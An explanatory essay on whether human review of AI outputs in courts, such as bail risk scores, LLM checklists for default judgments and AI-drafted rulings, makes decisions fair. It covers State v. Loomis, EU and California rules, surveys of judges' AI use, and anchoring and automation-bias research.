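# Human review of AI outputs in courts: fairness, anchoring and automation bias

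## How AI output reaches a judge and what review involves

Courts in the United States, Brazil and elsewhere use artificial intelligence (AI) to help prepare decisions. Some programs estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, others check whether a filing is complete, and language models summarize evidence and draft rulings. A person usually still makes the decision. In this arrangement, called a human in the loop, a reviewer sees the AI output before it takes effect and can change or reject it. The reviewer may be a judge, magistrate, clerk or arbitrator. Any output that points to a result counts as a recommendation, and a decision that departs from it is an override.

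Letting a human reviewer override a program's output is the standard response to concerns that the program will make mistakes or treat some people worse than others. How well this works depends heavily on what the reviewer can examine, which varies with the kind of output.

### Three kinds of output

A pretrial risk score comes from a risk assessment instrument, a formula that uses recorded facts to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied one such instrument, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A reviewer can check only the facts that went into the formula, not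 whether a score of 5 is right, because nothing in the file shows what the defendant will do.

AI can answer checklist questions about what is already in a case's documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where companies that buy unpaid consumer debts sue the debtors. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of that court's debt collection cases. When nobody responds, the company asks for a default judgment, a ruling in its favor without a contest. The company must still meet conditions set by California law, such as showing that it sued within four years of the last payment. The prototype uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to find the relevant passages and mark each condition "Satisfied" or "Not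 Satisfied". In one example, it also shows a sentence from page 2 of the complaint that dates the last payment to December 4, 2022. The reviewer can open that page and then records their own answer.

A reviewer can confirm a quotation like that in seconds, but confirming that nothing is missing takes longer. The software retrieves four or ten pages for each condition, out of about 55 in an average case, so a reviewer who suspects that another document contradicts the quoted one has to search for it.

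Drafts and summaries are the hardest AI outputs to review because they arrive as finished prose. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which one US judge said a colleague's AI summary of a transcript had included a witness who never testified. The account is second-hand, but it illustrates the difficulty, since an invented witness reads just like a real one and only someone who knows the transcript would notice. Drafts can also introduce errors into the court's own orders. In 2025, two judges acknowledged that staff had used AI tools to help draft orders that later proved to contain errors, PYMNTS reported.

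### A bail hearing, step by step

After an arrest, a judge holds a short first hearing to decide whether the defendant may go home until the case ends, and on what terms. Because no court has yet found the defendant guilty, there is wide agreement that jail before trial is a last resort. The account below follows Imai and colleagues' description of the procedure in Dane County and notes where the judge could correct the tool or make a mistake by following it.

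Before the hearing, staff in the clerk's office search online records for nine factors, mainly past convictions and missed court dates. Age is the only demographic factor, so race and gender are not used. A wrong entry, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, raises the score as much as a correct one would. A judge who reads only the scores will carry the error into the decision, but one who also reads the criminal history listed on the printout may catch it, as may a defense attorney who has spoken to the client.

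The formula gives each factor a weight, which its designers calculated from past cases, and produces the three scores. The judge cannot change the weights, but can bear in mind that a score reflects how people with similar records have behaved on average, and that this defendant may differ from them in ways the records do not capture.

Next, a separate set of rules called the Decision Making Framework combines the scores with other considerations into one recommendation, either release on a signature (a signed promise to return) or release only against a cash deposit. This step involves a policy choice, because someone had to decide how high the risk must be before the court demands money, and data on missed court dates cannot settle that. A judge might accept the risk estimate and still think the threshold too strict, which would be a good reason for an override. But the printout delivers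 the estimate and threshold together, and a busy judge could easily take the recommendation as a finding about the defendant.

The judge receives the printout along with a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The order in which the judge reads them may matter, because a figure that a person sees first can pull their later estimate towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

Then the parties speak. The defense attorney sometimes tells the judge how long the defendant has lived in the area and whether they have a job or family there, usually based on a paralegal's interview. The prosecutor sometimes adds details about the arrest or the defendant's past. This is probably the judge's best opportunity to improve on the tool, because state law tells the judge to weigh ties to the community and none of the tool's nine factors covers them. But if the prosecutor dwells on old convictions that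 the score already takes into account, the judge may count them twice, an error that is harder to notice.

Finally, the judge orders release on a signature or sets cash bail, and may add conditions such as monitoring. The judge may follow, adapt or ignore the recommendation. A judge who accepts it instead of checking anything shows automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own work. That decision looks the same from the outside as one by a judge who checked everything and agreed.

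### Four meanings of "fair"

People who argue over whether such a hearing is fair may mean different things by "fair". They may mean that the court makes few mistakes, treats groups equally, or follows a proper procedure, or that the public sees the process as fair. A court can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Bail decisions can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a defendant whom the court considers too risky and jails or requires to pay cash bail, but who would have returned to court and committed no new crime if released without it. A false negative is a defendant whom the court releases as safe and who then misses court or commits a new crime. The same terms apply to the risk tool alone. A high score for someone who would have returned and committed no new crime is the tool's false positive, and it becomes the court's mistake only if the judge acts on it. The false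 positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of defendants who would have returned and committed no new crime if released.

That rate is very hard to measure. Imai and colleagues had data on 1,891 defendants in Dane County, from cases with and without scores shown to the judge. The judge released 1,410 of them on a signature, and 439 of those later failed to appear. Not all 439 releases were errors of judgment, because if the law favors release at a one-in-five risk, one in five of the people at that level will miss court even when every release was right. The judge required cash from the other 481, of whom 362 had no missed court date. Some of these were surely false positives, but nobody can count them, because a defendant who could not pay and sat in jail had no chance to miss a date, and one who paid might have returned without paying. A court therefore learns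 about its false negatives but almost never about its false positives, which leaves a cautious judge, and anyone who later evaluates that judge, with one-sided evidence about the judge's errors.

Equal treatment of groups depends on who bears the mistakes. Two courts could make the same number of errors, with one spreading them evenly while most of the other's false positives involve Black defendants. This can happen even when a formula leaves out race, because past convictions depend partly on where the police have made arrests. Worledge and colleagues tested their checklist tool by replacing defendants' names in 155 cases with names common among Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women. Average accuracy differed between groups by less than one percentage point. This is reassuring about names, but the test did not cover addresses or spending patterns, which could also reveal a person's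 background, and it measured the software's accuracy before any reviewer had acted on its output.

In a proper procedure, the parties get a hearing and reasons from a decision-maker who is accountable for the result, and accuracy does not replace these. *Judge AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model decided the same cases that human judges had decided in an earlier study. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did. It also followed the rules about as strictly as a group of students did, and few people would want those students as judges. Whether the model was the better judge depends on what one thinks a judge is for, and lawyers have long disagreed about that.

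Procedural rules also affect whether the parties know that a judge used AI. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* that a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges allows AI at practically every stage of a decision, including drafting the judgment. The courts must log this use internally, but Brazil's national rules let the judge decide whether to mention it in the ruling. A losing party who does not know that a model wrote the first draft has little reason to ask how carefully the judge read it.

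*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, cites a 2018 Pew Research Center poll in which 56 percent of Americans found it unacceptable to use computer risk scores for people up for parole, and 42 percent found it acceptable. Public perceptions of fairness can differ from actual performance. People might be reassured by a reviewer who never catches an error, or might never trust an accurate tool.

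### How many judges use AI

The best figures for the United States come from the survey by Jaitley and colleagues at Northwestern University. They drew a random sample of 502 from a list of 1,738 active federal judges, in proportion to the number of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Between December 2 and 19, 2025, 112 of the sampled judges (22.3 percent) responded. Bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate, at 33.7 percent. Only six appeals judges responded, too few to support any conclusion about their courts. Daniel Linna, one of the researchers, says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that he knows of no earlier study with a random sample of federal judges.

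The researchers named twelve products, from ChatGPT to the AI research functions in the legal database Westlaw, and asked how often each judge used them at work. Slightly over 60 percent had used at least one, 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily, and 38.4 percent had never used any. In answer to a later question, however, 51 percent ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the products. The share of judges who use AI is therefore about 60 percent or about half, depending on the question, and many of them use it rarely.

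Of the 110 judges who answered the survey's question about how they use AI, 30 percent used it for legal research and 15.5 percent used it to review documents. Five used it to inform decisions, two to make them, and two to draft documents for filing in a case. Most of these uses are quite different from recommending how to rule. The survey's list of products included no risk assessment instrument, so the survey does not measure how often judges see bail scores.

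Judges reported somewhat more use by their chambers staff, with 39.8 percent saying that staff used AI for legal research. About a quarter had no official policy on AI, and a fifth formally prohibited it. A few wrote that they did not know what their staff did. This points to a weakness in relying on a human in the loop, since a judge who does not know that a memo came from a language model has no reason to check it as AI output.

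Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at 9 percentage points either way. That covers random sampling error, but not the larger uncertainty about whether the 390 judges who did not reply resemble the 112 who did. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to respond, or judges who use it may have preferred not to say.

Newer figures suggest heavier use in state courts, though on weaker evidence. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (August 2026) reports an online survey of 116 state and local judges and court staff. About half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research, and the most common use across all respondents was drafting and editing documents. Most relied on public tools such as ChatGPT. The report does not describe how it found its respondents, and its publisher's parent company sells legal AI. The National Center for State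 Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on 13 interviews with judges in ten states. All of them used AI, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, but they were interviewed as early adopters, so the result does not indicate how common AI use is among judges in general.

Brazil's courts appear to be further along in adopting AI. Camargo (2026) reports in *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* that 94 percent of the country's judicial bodies use AI. Motta (December 2026) reports a steep rise in use by individual judges in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Only 5.5 percent of judges systematically disclose that they use AI, according to data from the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts.

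### Three questions about review

Whether human review makes the use of AI output fair depends first on whether reviewers correct errors. Human reviewers miss errors even without AI. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment, and found that 4 percent had defects that should have blocked the judgment altogether. Fairness also depends on whether the AI output sways the reviewer. A judge who would have decided a case correctly alone may get it wrong after seeing a bad recommendation.

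It is unclear whether AI still saves time when review is thorough. The Los Angeles court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each default judgment request, while the research assistants who applied the full guidelines for the audit needed 14.1 minutes. In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026), Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, says that he moved to a civil court in 2025 only because he was willing to use AI on its enormous caseload, and that he and his staff always check everything. If checking takes as long as doing the work unaided, it is hard to see how AI saves him time.

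## The argument that a judge's final say makes the process fair

People who defend the use of these tools usually point out that a human makes the final decision. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Ten of them concerned controversial risk tools in the United States, and all ten stressed the user's discretion to depart from the score. The argument behind this defense has four steps:

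1. The tool will sometimes be wrong, and may be wrong more often about some groups than others.
2. The judge has the authority to reject its output, and also has the information, time and will to notice when it is wrong.
3. A judge who notices an error will act on it.
4. The decision is therefore the judge's own, and it is fair.

Few people dispute that the tools make mistakes. The judge's authority is set out in the rules. In Dane County, for example, the judge may ignore the recommendation.

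Laws and contracts determine what information the judge gets to see, but whether that information is enough to reveal an error depends on the kind of output. The time available for review depends on budgets and caseloads, and the Los Angeles court's attorneys spend only about four minutes on each default judgment request.

A rule can tell judges to check an AI's recommendations and act on their own judgment, but only evidence about their decisions can show whether they do. Judges also have to override recommendations in the right cases. A judge who rejects good recommendations as readily as bad ones is independent but may make the results worse. Studies of several US courts suggest that this can happen.

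Once a judge signs a decision, it is legally the judge's own, and the parties know whose reasons to attack on appeal. The signature does not show that the decision is accurate or that it treats groups equally. Those kinds of fairness depend on how judges behave when they review AI outputs, so they need separate evidence.

A more modest version of the argument is that a judge will catch some of the tool's errors, so review is better than letting the tool decide alone. That is plausible, but the usual alternative to a judge reviewing the tool's output is a judge working without the tool. Adding the tool is an improvement only if it prevents more mistakes than it leads the judge to make.

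### State v. Loomis

A well-known Wisconsin ruling shows how courts use this argument. Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

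The judge received a background report that included results from COMPAS, a risk assessment instrument designed by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. It rated Loomis high risk on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence.

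The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him. The vote was 7–0, and two justices added their own opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

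He objected, among other things, that he could not check how the formula had weighed his answers, because Northpointe treats it as a trade secret. The justices replied that he could at least check the answers. The printout listed 21 of them, including twelve earlier arrests, and he was free to contest any entry or offer other evidence that the score was wrong. But if every entry is correct and the formula gives one too much weight, neither the defendant nor the judge can learn that from the printout.

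Loomis also claimed a right to a sentence based on him as an individual and not on statistics about a group. The court relied most on the judge's discretion in rejecting this claim. The justices accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person, and that someone who has never committed a violent offense can still score high for violence. But they wrote that they "expect that circuit courts will exercise discretion" with each defendant. They noted that Wisconsin's corrections department predicts its own staff will disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, but they cited no figures on how often judges disagree with the scores, or how often judges are right when they do.

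Loomis's remaining objection was that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court held that this makes the scores more accurate, and that he had not shown the judge relied on gender.

The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And any background report that contains COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

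- Northpointe has refused to disclose how the formula weighs its factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin;
- its intended use was in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

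These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score but little guidance on how to use it. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants does not learn by how much, or whether it has done so in the case at hand. One judge might discount all such scores and another none, and both could say they had taken the warning into account.

The trial judge had sentenced Loomis without these warnings. The supreme court upheld the sentence anyway, finding that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". The main evidence was his own statement, at a later hearing, that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may well have been right, given Loomis's record. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

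But the two charges carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years, and a judge could justify many sentences within that range on the same facts. The other factors show that this sentence was permissible, but not that the judge would have chosen it without seeing the scores. Green cites studies in which people changed their decisions in response to automated advice without realizing it, so the judge's own account cannot settle the matter either.

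The two separate opinions dealt with some of these weaknesses. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. She took the distinction from a dictionary, and it is hard to see how an appeals court could tell whether a judge had considered the tool or relied on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the supreme court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a "significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The seven justices could not find out how COMPAS worked even in a case about it, so a trial judge who is given its scores as a bar chart is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

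### European rules on automated decisions

Under European law, it matters more whether the human has any real influence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has several exceptions, and a separate directive puts similar limits on criminal law enforcement agencies. The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole, because an agency might escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces.

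The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores of how likely people are to pay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only provided information and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) take the ruling to mean that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome.

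If the same reasoning applied to bail, a judge's legal power to ignore a score would not be enough. It would also matter how closely the judge's decisions follow the scores in practice. However, the ruling concerned a private lender, and it is uncertain how far it extends to courtrooms.

It is also hard to measure how much a reviewer contributes. Green reports that some regulators' guidance treats a process as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But frequent agreement could mean either that reviewers are careless or that the tool is good and most cases are easy. Reviewers who had to disagree a certain number of times would probably override some correct recommendations.

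Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead specifies what human overseers must be able to do when a system is classed as high-risk. Górski (2023) notes in *Why a Human Court?* that the European Commission's 2021 proposal put tools that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, in this class. The final Act kept them there. Corrêa and colleagues explain that the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard the output and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias. The organization that uses the system must choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority.

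By naming automation bias, lawmakers acknowledged that a reviewer with full authority may still defer to the machine. But awareness of the bias is only a modest remedy. Green cites research in which it persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act does not guarantee reviewers enough time. They also criticize it for leaving most of the design of oversight to the company that builds the system, which may know little about where its customers will use it. For instance, a court might want its judges to form a view of the case before they see the output, but the software might always display the output first.

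Courts do not have to comply with these duties yet. An amending regulation moved the deadline for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The oversight duties have not changed. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that they only bought time.

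### California's ban on delegation

California has adopted a much shorter rule for arbitrators, the private decision-makers parties can use instead of a court. SB 574, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or similar content. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record unless they first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which reproduces the text, notes that most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after they are signed, which would be 2027 for this one.

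The law does not define "delegate", which matters for a product already on the market, the American Arbitration Association's "AI Arbitrator". It drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review, edit and sign. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* reports the association's estimate that this would cut a low-budget construction case without live witnesses from 60–75 days to 30–45. The same article warned that an earlier version of the bill would make the product virtually unusable.

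Legislators later removed some of the restrictions, including a ban on using AI to replace an arbitrator's independent analysis, but kept the sentence on delegation. If delegating means giving up the final decision, the product is legal, because a human signs the award. If it also includes letting the AI weigh the evidence first, the product may be illegal even when the human reviews the draft carefully.

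SB 574 requires less of judges than of lawyers. In June 2026 the bill would have made judges disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). Legislators replaced this with an instruction to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard on generative AI. Under that standard, judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material and should consider disclosing its use in content they provide to the public. Lawyers must now tell the court about any use of generative AI in the documents they submit. A party could therefore learn that the opposing lawyer used AI but not that the judge did.

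### Green's case against oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 policies like these, of which 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of these policies falsely assume people can do something that, according to most of the evidence, they cannot do reliably.

An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and in most of the studies Green cites they could not. Where policies require meaningful review, reviewers are supposed to understand the tool and weigh its output against everything else in the case. But Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to put more trust in wrong recommendations, and another in which people became worse at detecting a model's errors when they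 could see how it worked.

He also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the "ironies of automation". Organizations adopt a tool because it does some task better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to supervise it, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green's argument is strongest for risk scores and weaker for checklist answers, because the reviewer can look up the quoted passage. He wrote in 2022, mostly about predictions, and his evidence does not establish how well people review drafts or summaries.

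Green argues that ineffective oversight does damage because a human's presence reassures lawmakers and the public, and agencies can then adopt tools that they would otherwise have to improve or abandon. Critics call the deliberate use of a nominal reviewer for this purpose human-washing. Loomis is one of Green's main examples. If the justices would not have trusted COMPAS to determine a sentence without a judge, he sees little evidence to support trusting it when a judge is involved.

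He also accuses the court of contradicting itself. It praised risk tools for improving sentencing, which they can do only by changing some decisions, but then approved the use of this one because the tool had made no difference.

He slightly overstates the contradiction. The court prohibited judges from making the score the deciding factor, so they can still give it some weight. The court also approved some uses, such as setting the conditions of supervision and diverting low-risk offenders from prison, though the second is hard to reconcile with its rule that scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison. But its reason for upholding Loomis's sentence depends on the score having had almost no effect, and a tool that never affects decisions is useless.

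Green would shift the burden of proof to the institutions that want to use these tools. Before adopting one, an agency would have to show in writing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. It would also need experimental evidence that people can oversee the tool as planned and that they make better decisions with it. He suggests testing this with members of the public first and then with practitioners, and monitoring overrides while the tool is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. If the agency lacked good evidence, people would keep making the decision without the tool.

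Under this system, Wisconsin would have had to test COMPAS on its own population and on judges before anyone used it in sentencing. Instead, the state supreme court allowed judges to use it and required a warning that no study had tested it on Wisconsin's population.

A drawback of the proposal is that it treats unaided human judgment as the safe option. People working without AI granted the defective default judgments that the Los Angeles audit found. If a tool would have caught some of those errors, similar ones will keep getting through while institutions gather proof. Still, it seems right to put the burden of proof on institutions, because they can run the necessary tests and an individual defendant cannot.

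### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

Someone could accept much of this evidence and still want a person to decide. Corrêa and colleagues identify three claims in the literature that link human oversight to fairness. The first is that people can correct an AI system's errors and biases, which Green disputes. The second is that oversight gives the law a person to hold accountable, since an AI system cannot be liable. The third is that people bring empathy, which helps them understand circumstances that the system leaves out. The second and third claims could be true even if review does not improve accuracy.

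Accountability is perhaps the simplest of these reasons. A judge explains the reasoning behind a decision, and the losing party can challenge that reasoning on appeal. But accountability requires more than the judge's signature. If the reasoning came from a draft that the judge cannot explain, nobody can answer the losing party's objections.

Empathy matters because a formula gives the same score to everyone with the same record. A judge can ask why a defendant missed a court date, and can treat someone who was in the hospital differently from someone who fled. Green himself argues that algorithms are less suitable for decisions that require more discretion. But judges may sympathize with some defendants more than with others. Corrêa and colleagues distinguish empathy from fairness because fairness also involves treating people by consistent standards.

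Górski bases his case for human judges on the right to a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights has held that this right is effective only if the parties are "truly 'heard'", meaning that the court properly examines their arguments and evidence. This duty concerns how the court reaches its decision, so a court that ignores a party's main argument can violate it even if the result is correct.

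Górski thinks an AI judge could be as independent as a human one, given the right safeguards, and he observes that experts can inspect a dataset but not a judge's mind. But he argues that AI could not weigh complicated evidence or keep up with a society's changing sense of justice. He wrote this in 2023 about AI "in its current state of development", and language models have improved a great deal since. His more durable argument is that the parties are entitled to have someone consider their case properly, and a judge who merely signs a draft has not done so, even if the draft is accurate.

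These are good reasons to have a human judge, but not to give the judge an AI tool. A judge working alone already offers accountability, empathy and a hearing. If a court introduces a tool, these reasons raise the standard for review, because a reviewer who barely looks at the case provides none of these benefits, except that people can perhaps still blame the reviewer for the decision.

### Who takes the blame

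A reviewer who is there to be accountable may be blamed for errors they had no means of preventing. Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Green cites, called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly protect the organizations that built and chose the system by taking the blame for an accident.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation, which the chief called "sloppy". The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible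 because they chose to put such a system into use.

Judges are better protected than detectives because they are hard to discipline and people generally cannot sue them over their rulings. Clerks and arbitrators may be more exposed. But even a judge can face public anger, which is likely to be directed more at mistaken releases than at needless detentions. If a judge overrides a high risk score and the defendant then commits a serious crime, the override is on record, whereas a needless detention is almost never discovered. A judge who fears blame therefore has a reason to follow a high score even when it looks wrong, which undermines the assumption that judges will act on the errors they notice.

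Corrêa and colleagues find a similar mismatch between responsibility and control in the AI Act. The company that builds the system decides most of the oversight measures, and the organization that uses it decides how reviewers work. They call the person who checks the output "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They recommend that the company and the organization plan the oversight together before the system goes into service, and that the organization test the reviewer's tasks before assigning them to anyone. A judge who had time to read a draft and did not read it deserves blame for its mistakes, but if the judge had only four minutes and the tool's formula was secret, the people who bought the tool and set the caseload should answer for the error.

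## Anchoring: how a suggested figure shifts a judge's own estimate

Seeing a risk score may change a judge's own estimate, even if the judge is free to ignore the score. This counts as anchoring only if the estimate moves further towards the score than the information in the score justifies. Whether a shift of a given size is a mistake therefore depends on how reliable the score is.

The cleanest experiments use figures that plainly have no bearing on the answer. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Each person first spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number. People who got 10 guessed 25 percent on average, and people who got 65 guessed 45 percent.

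### The dice experiment

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack did much the same with German legal professionals in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Englich describes the procedure in *Blind or Biased?* (2006). Participants read the case file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then threw dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand and wrote the result on their questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was always either three or nine months. The participants then took the role of the judge and sentenced the woman.

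Although 79 percent of them said that the demand was irrelevant to their decision, those who threw a nine gave longer sentences than those who threw a three. The averages were eight months and five months, according to a passage by Kahneman on Quotewise.

Researchers measure the strength of the pull with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (mean answer after high anchor − mean answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

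An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means people's answers moved as far as the anchors did. For the dice experiment, the index is (8 − 5) ÷ (9 − 3) = 0.5, or 50 percent. Because the means of 8 and 5 are rounded to whole months, the exact index could be from about 33 to 67 percent. For the wheel of fortune, it is 20 ÷ 55, or 36 percent.

Kahneman writes that experienced judges threw the dice, but according to Englich's own account, they were junior lawyers with some initial experience in criminal courts. In a companion experiment, the researchers simply told practicing judges and prosecutors, who had an average of thirteen years' experience, that the sentencing demand was a random number. They too gave longer sentences when the demand was higher.

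Because no real prosecutor throws dice, the same researchers also tested sources that a judge might actually encounter, such as a journalist asking whether the sentence would be higher or lower than three years, or a spectator shouting "Give him five years in jail!" Both had similar effects. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's *Anchoring effect* describes another experiment, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered the student's demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months, an anchoring index of about 36 percent.

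Experience did not reduce the effect in these studies. Englich reports that experienced judges differed from junior lawyers only in feeling much more certain about their equally biased sentences. This is a bad sign for human review, since a reviewer who feels certain has little reason to check again.

### Why a meaningless figure has an effect

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the figure they have seen, realize it is probably wrong, and move away from it until they reach an answer that seems acceptable. Suppose any sentence from five to eight months would seem acceptable for the shoplifter. A judge who starts at nine months stops at eight, while one who starts at three stops at five.

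Insufficient adjustment does not easily explain why plausible anchors also influence people, since people have no reason to adjust a figure that already seems acceptable. Englich cites evidence that insufficient adjustment contributes to anchoring only when the starting point is unacceptable and people have come up with it themselves. A later paper, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor.

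The main alternative is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. A judge deciding whether nine months could be right looks for facts that would support it, such as the woman's eleven earlier thefts. Those facts are then easier to recall when the judge chooses a sentence. A judge who had considered three months might have thought first about how little she took.

If the selective recall account is correct, the Loomis requirement that judges name other factors supporting the sentence is a weaker safeguard than it looks. A high score may have brought those factors to mind. The judge would then sincerely give reasons that fit the score, and an appeals court reading them would see nothing wrong.

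Another theory, scale distortion, holds that the anchor changes only how people turn their view of a case into a number, not the view itself. One experiment on civil cases offers some support, finding that larger claims raised the damages people awarded without changing how severe they thought the harm was. In a 2021 review, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues conclude that the evidence favors neither selective recall nor scale distortion, and that each may explain only part of the effect.

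### Experiments on judges

Most of what is known about anchoring in American judges comes from three researchers who persuaded sitting judges to decide hypothetical cases. An early paper of theirs, *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001), tested US federal magistrate judges. One case was a claim for damages. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss it because it allegedly did not involve more than $75,000, as certain lawsuits must to be heard in federal court.

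The motion had no merit and contained no information about the plaintiff's losses. But the judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, while those who had not seen it awarded $1,249,000, according to figures that Buck (2008) quotes. The motion lowered the average award by about $367,000, or nearly 30 percent. Buck points out that results like this would give lawyers a reason to file motions they expect to lose.

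Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, extended this work to over 600 trial judges in three countries. The judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, and the order in which they heard criminal cases also affected their sentences. They awarded more compensation when the researchers told them about a legal cap on damages, although a cap is meant to limit awards. A plaintiff's remark about an award on a "court TV show" also affected how much compensation they awarded.

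The researchers argue from these results that judges construct a figure on the spot from whatever is at hand, rather than starting with a fixed sense of what a case is worth that a stray number then disturbs. This is a stronger claim than that judges make errors. If they are right, the question of what a judge "would have decided" without the risk score may not have a precise answer.

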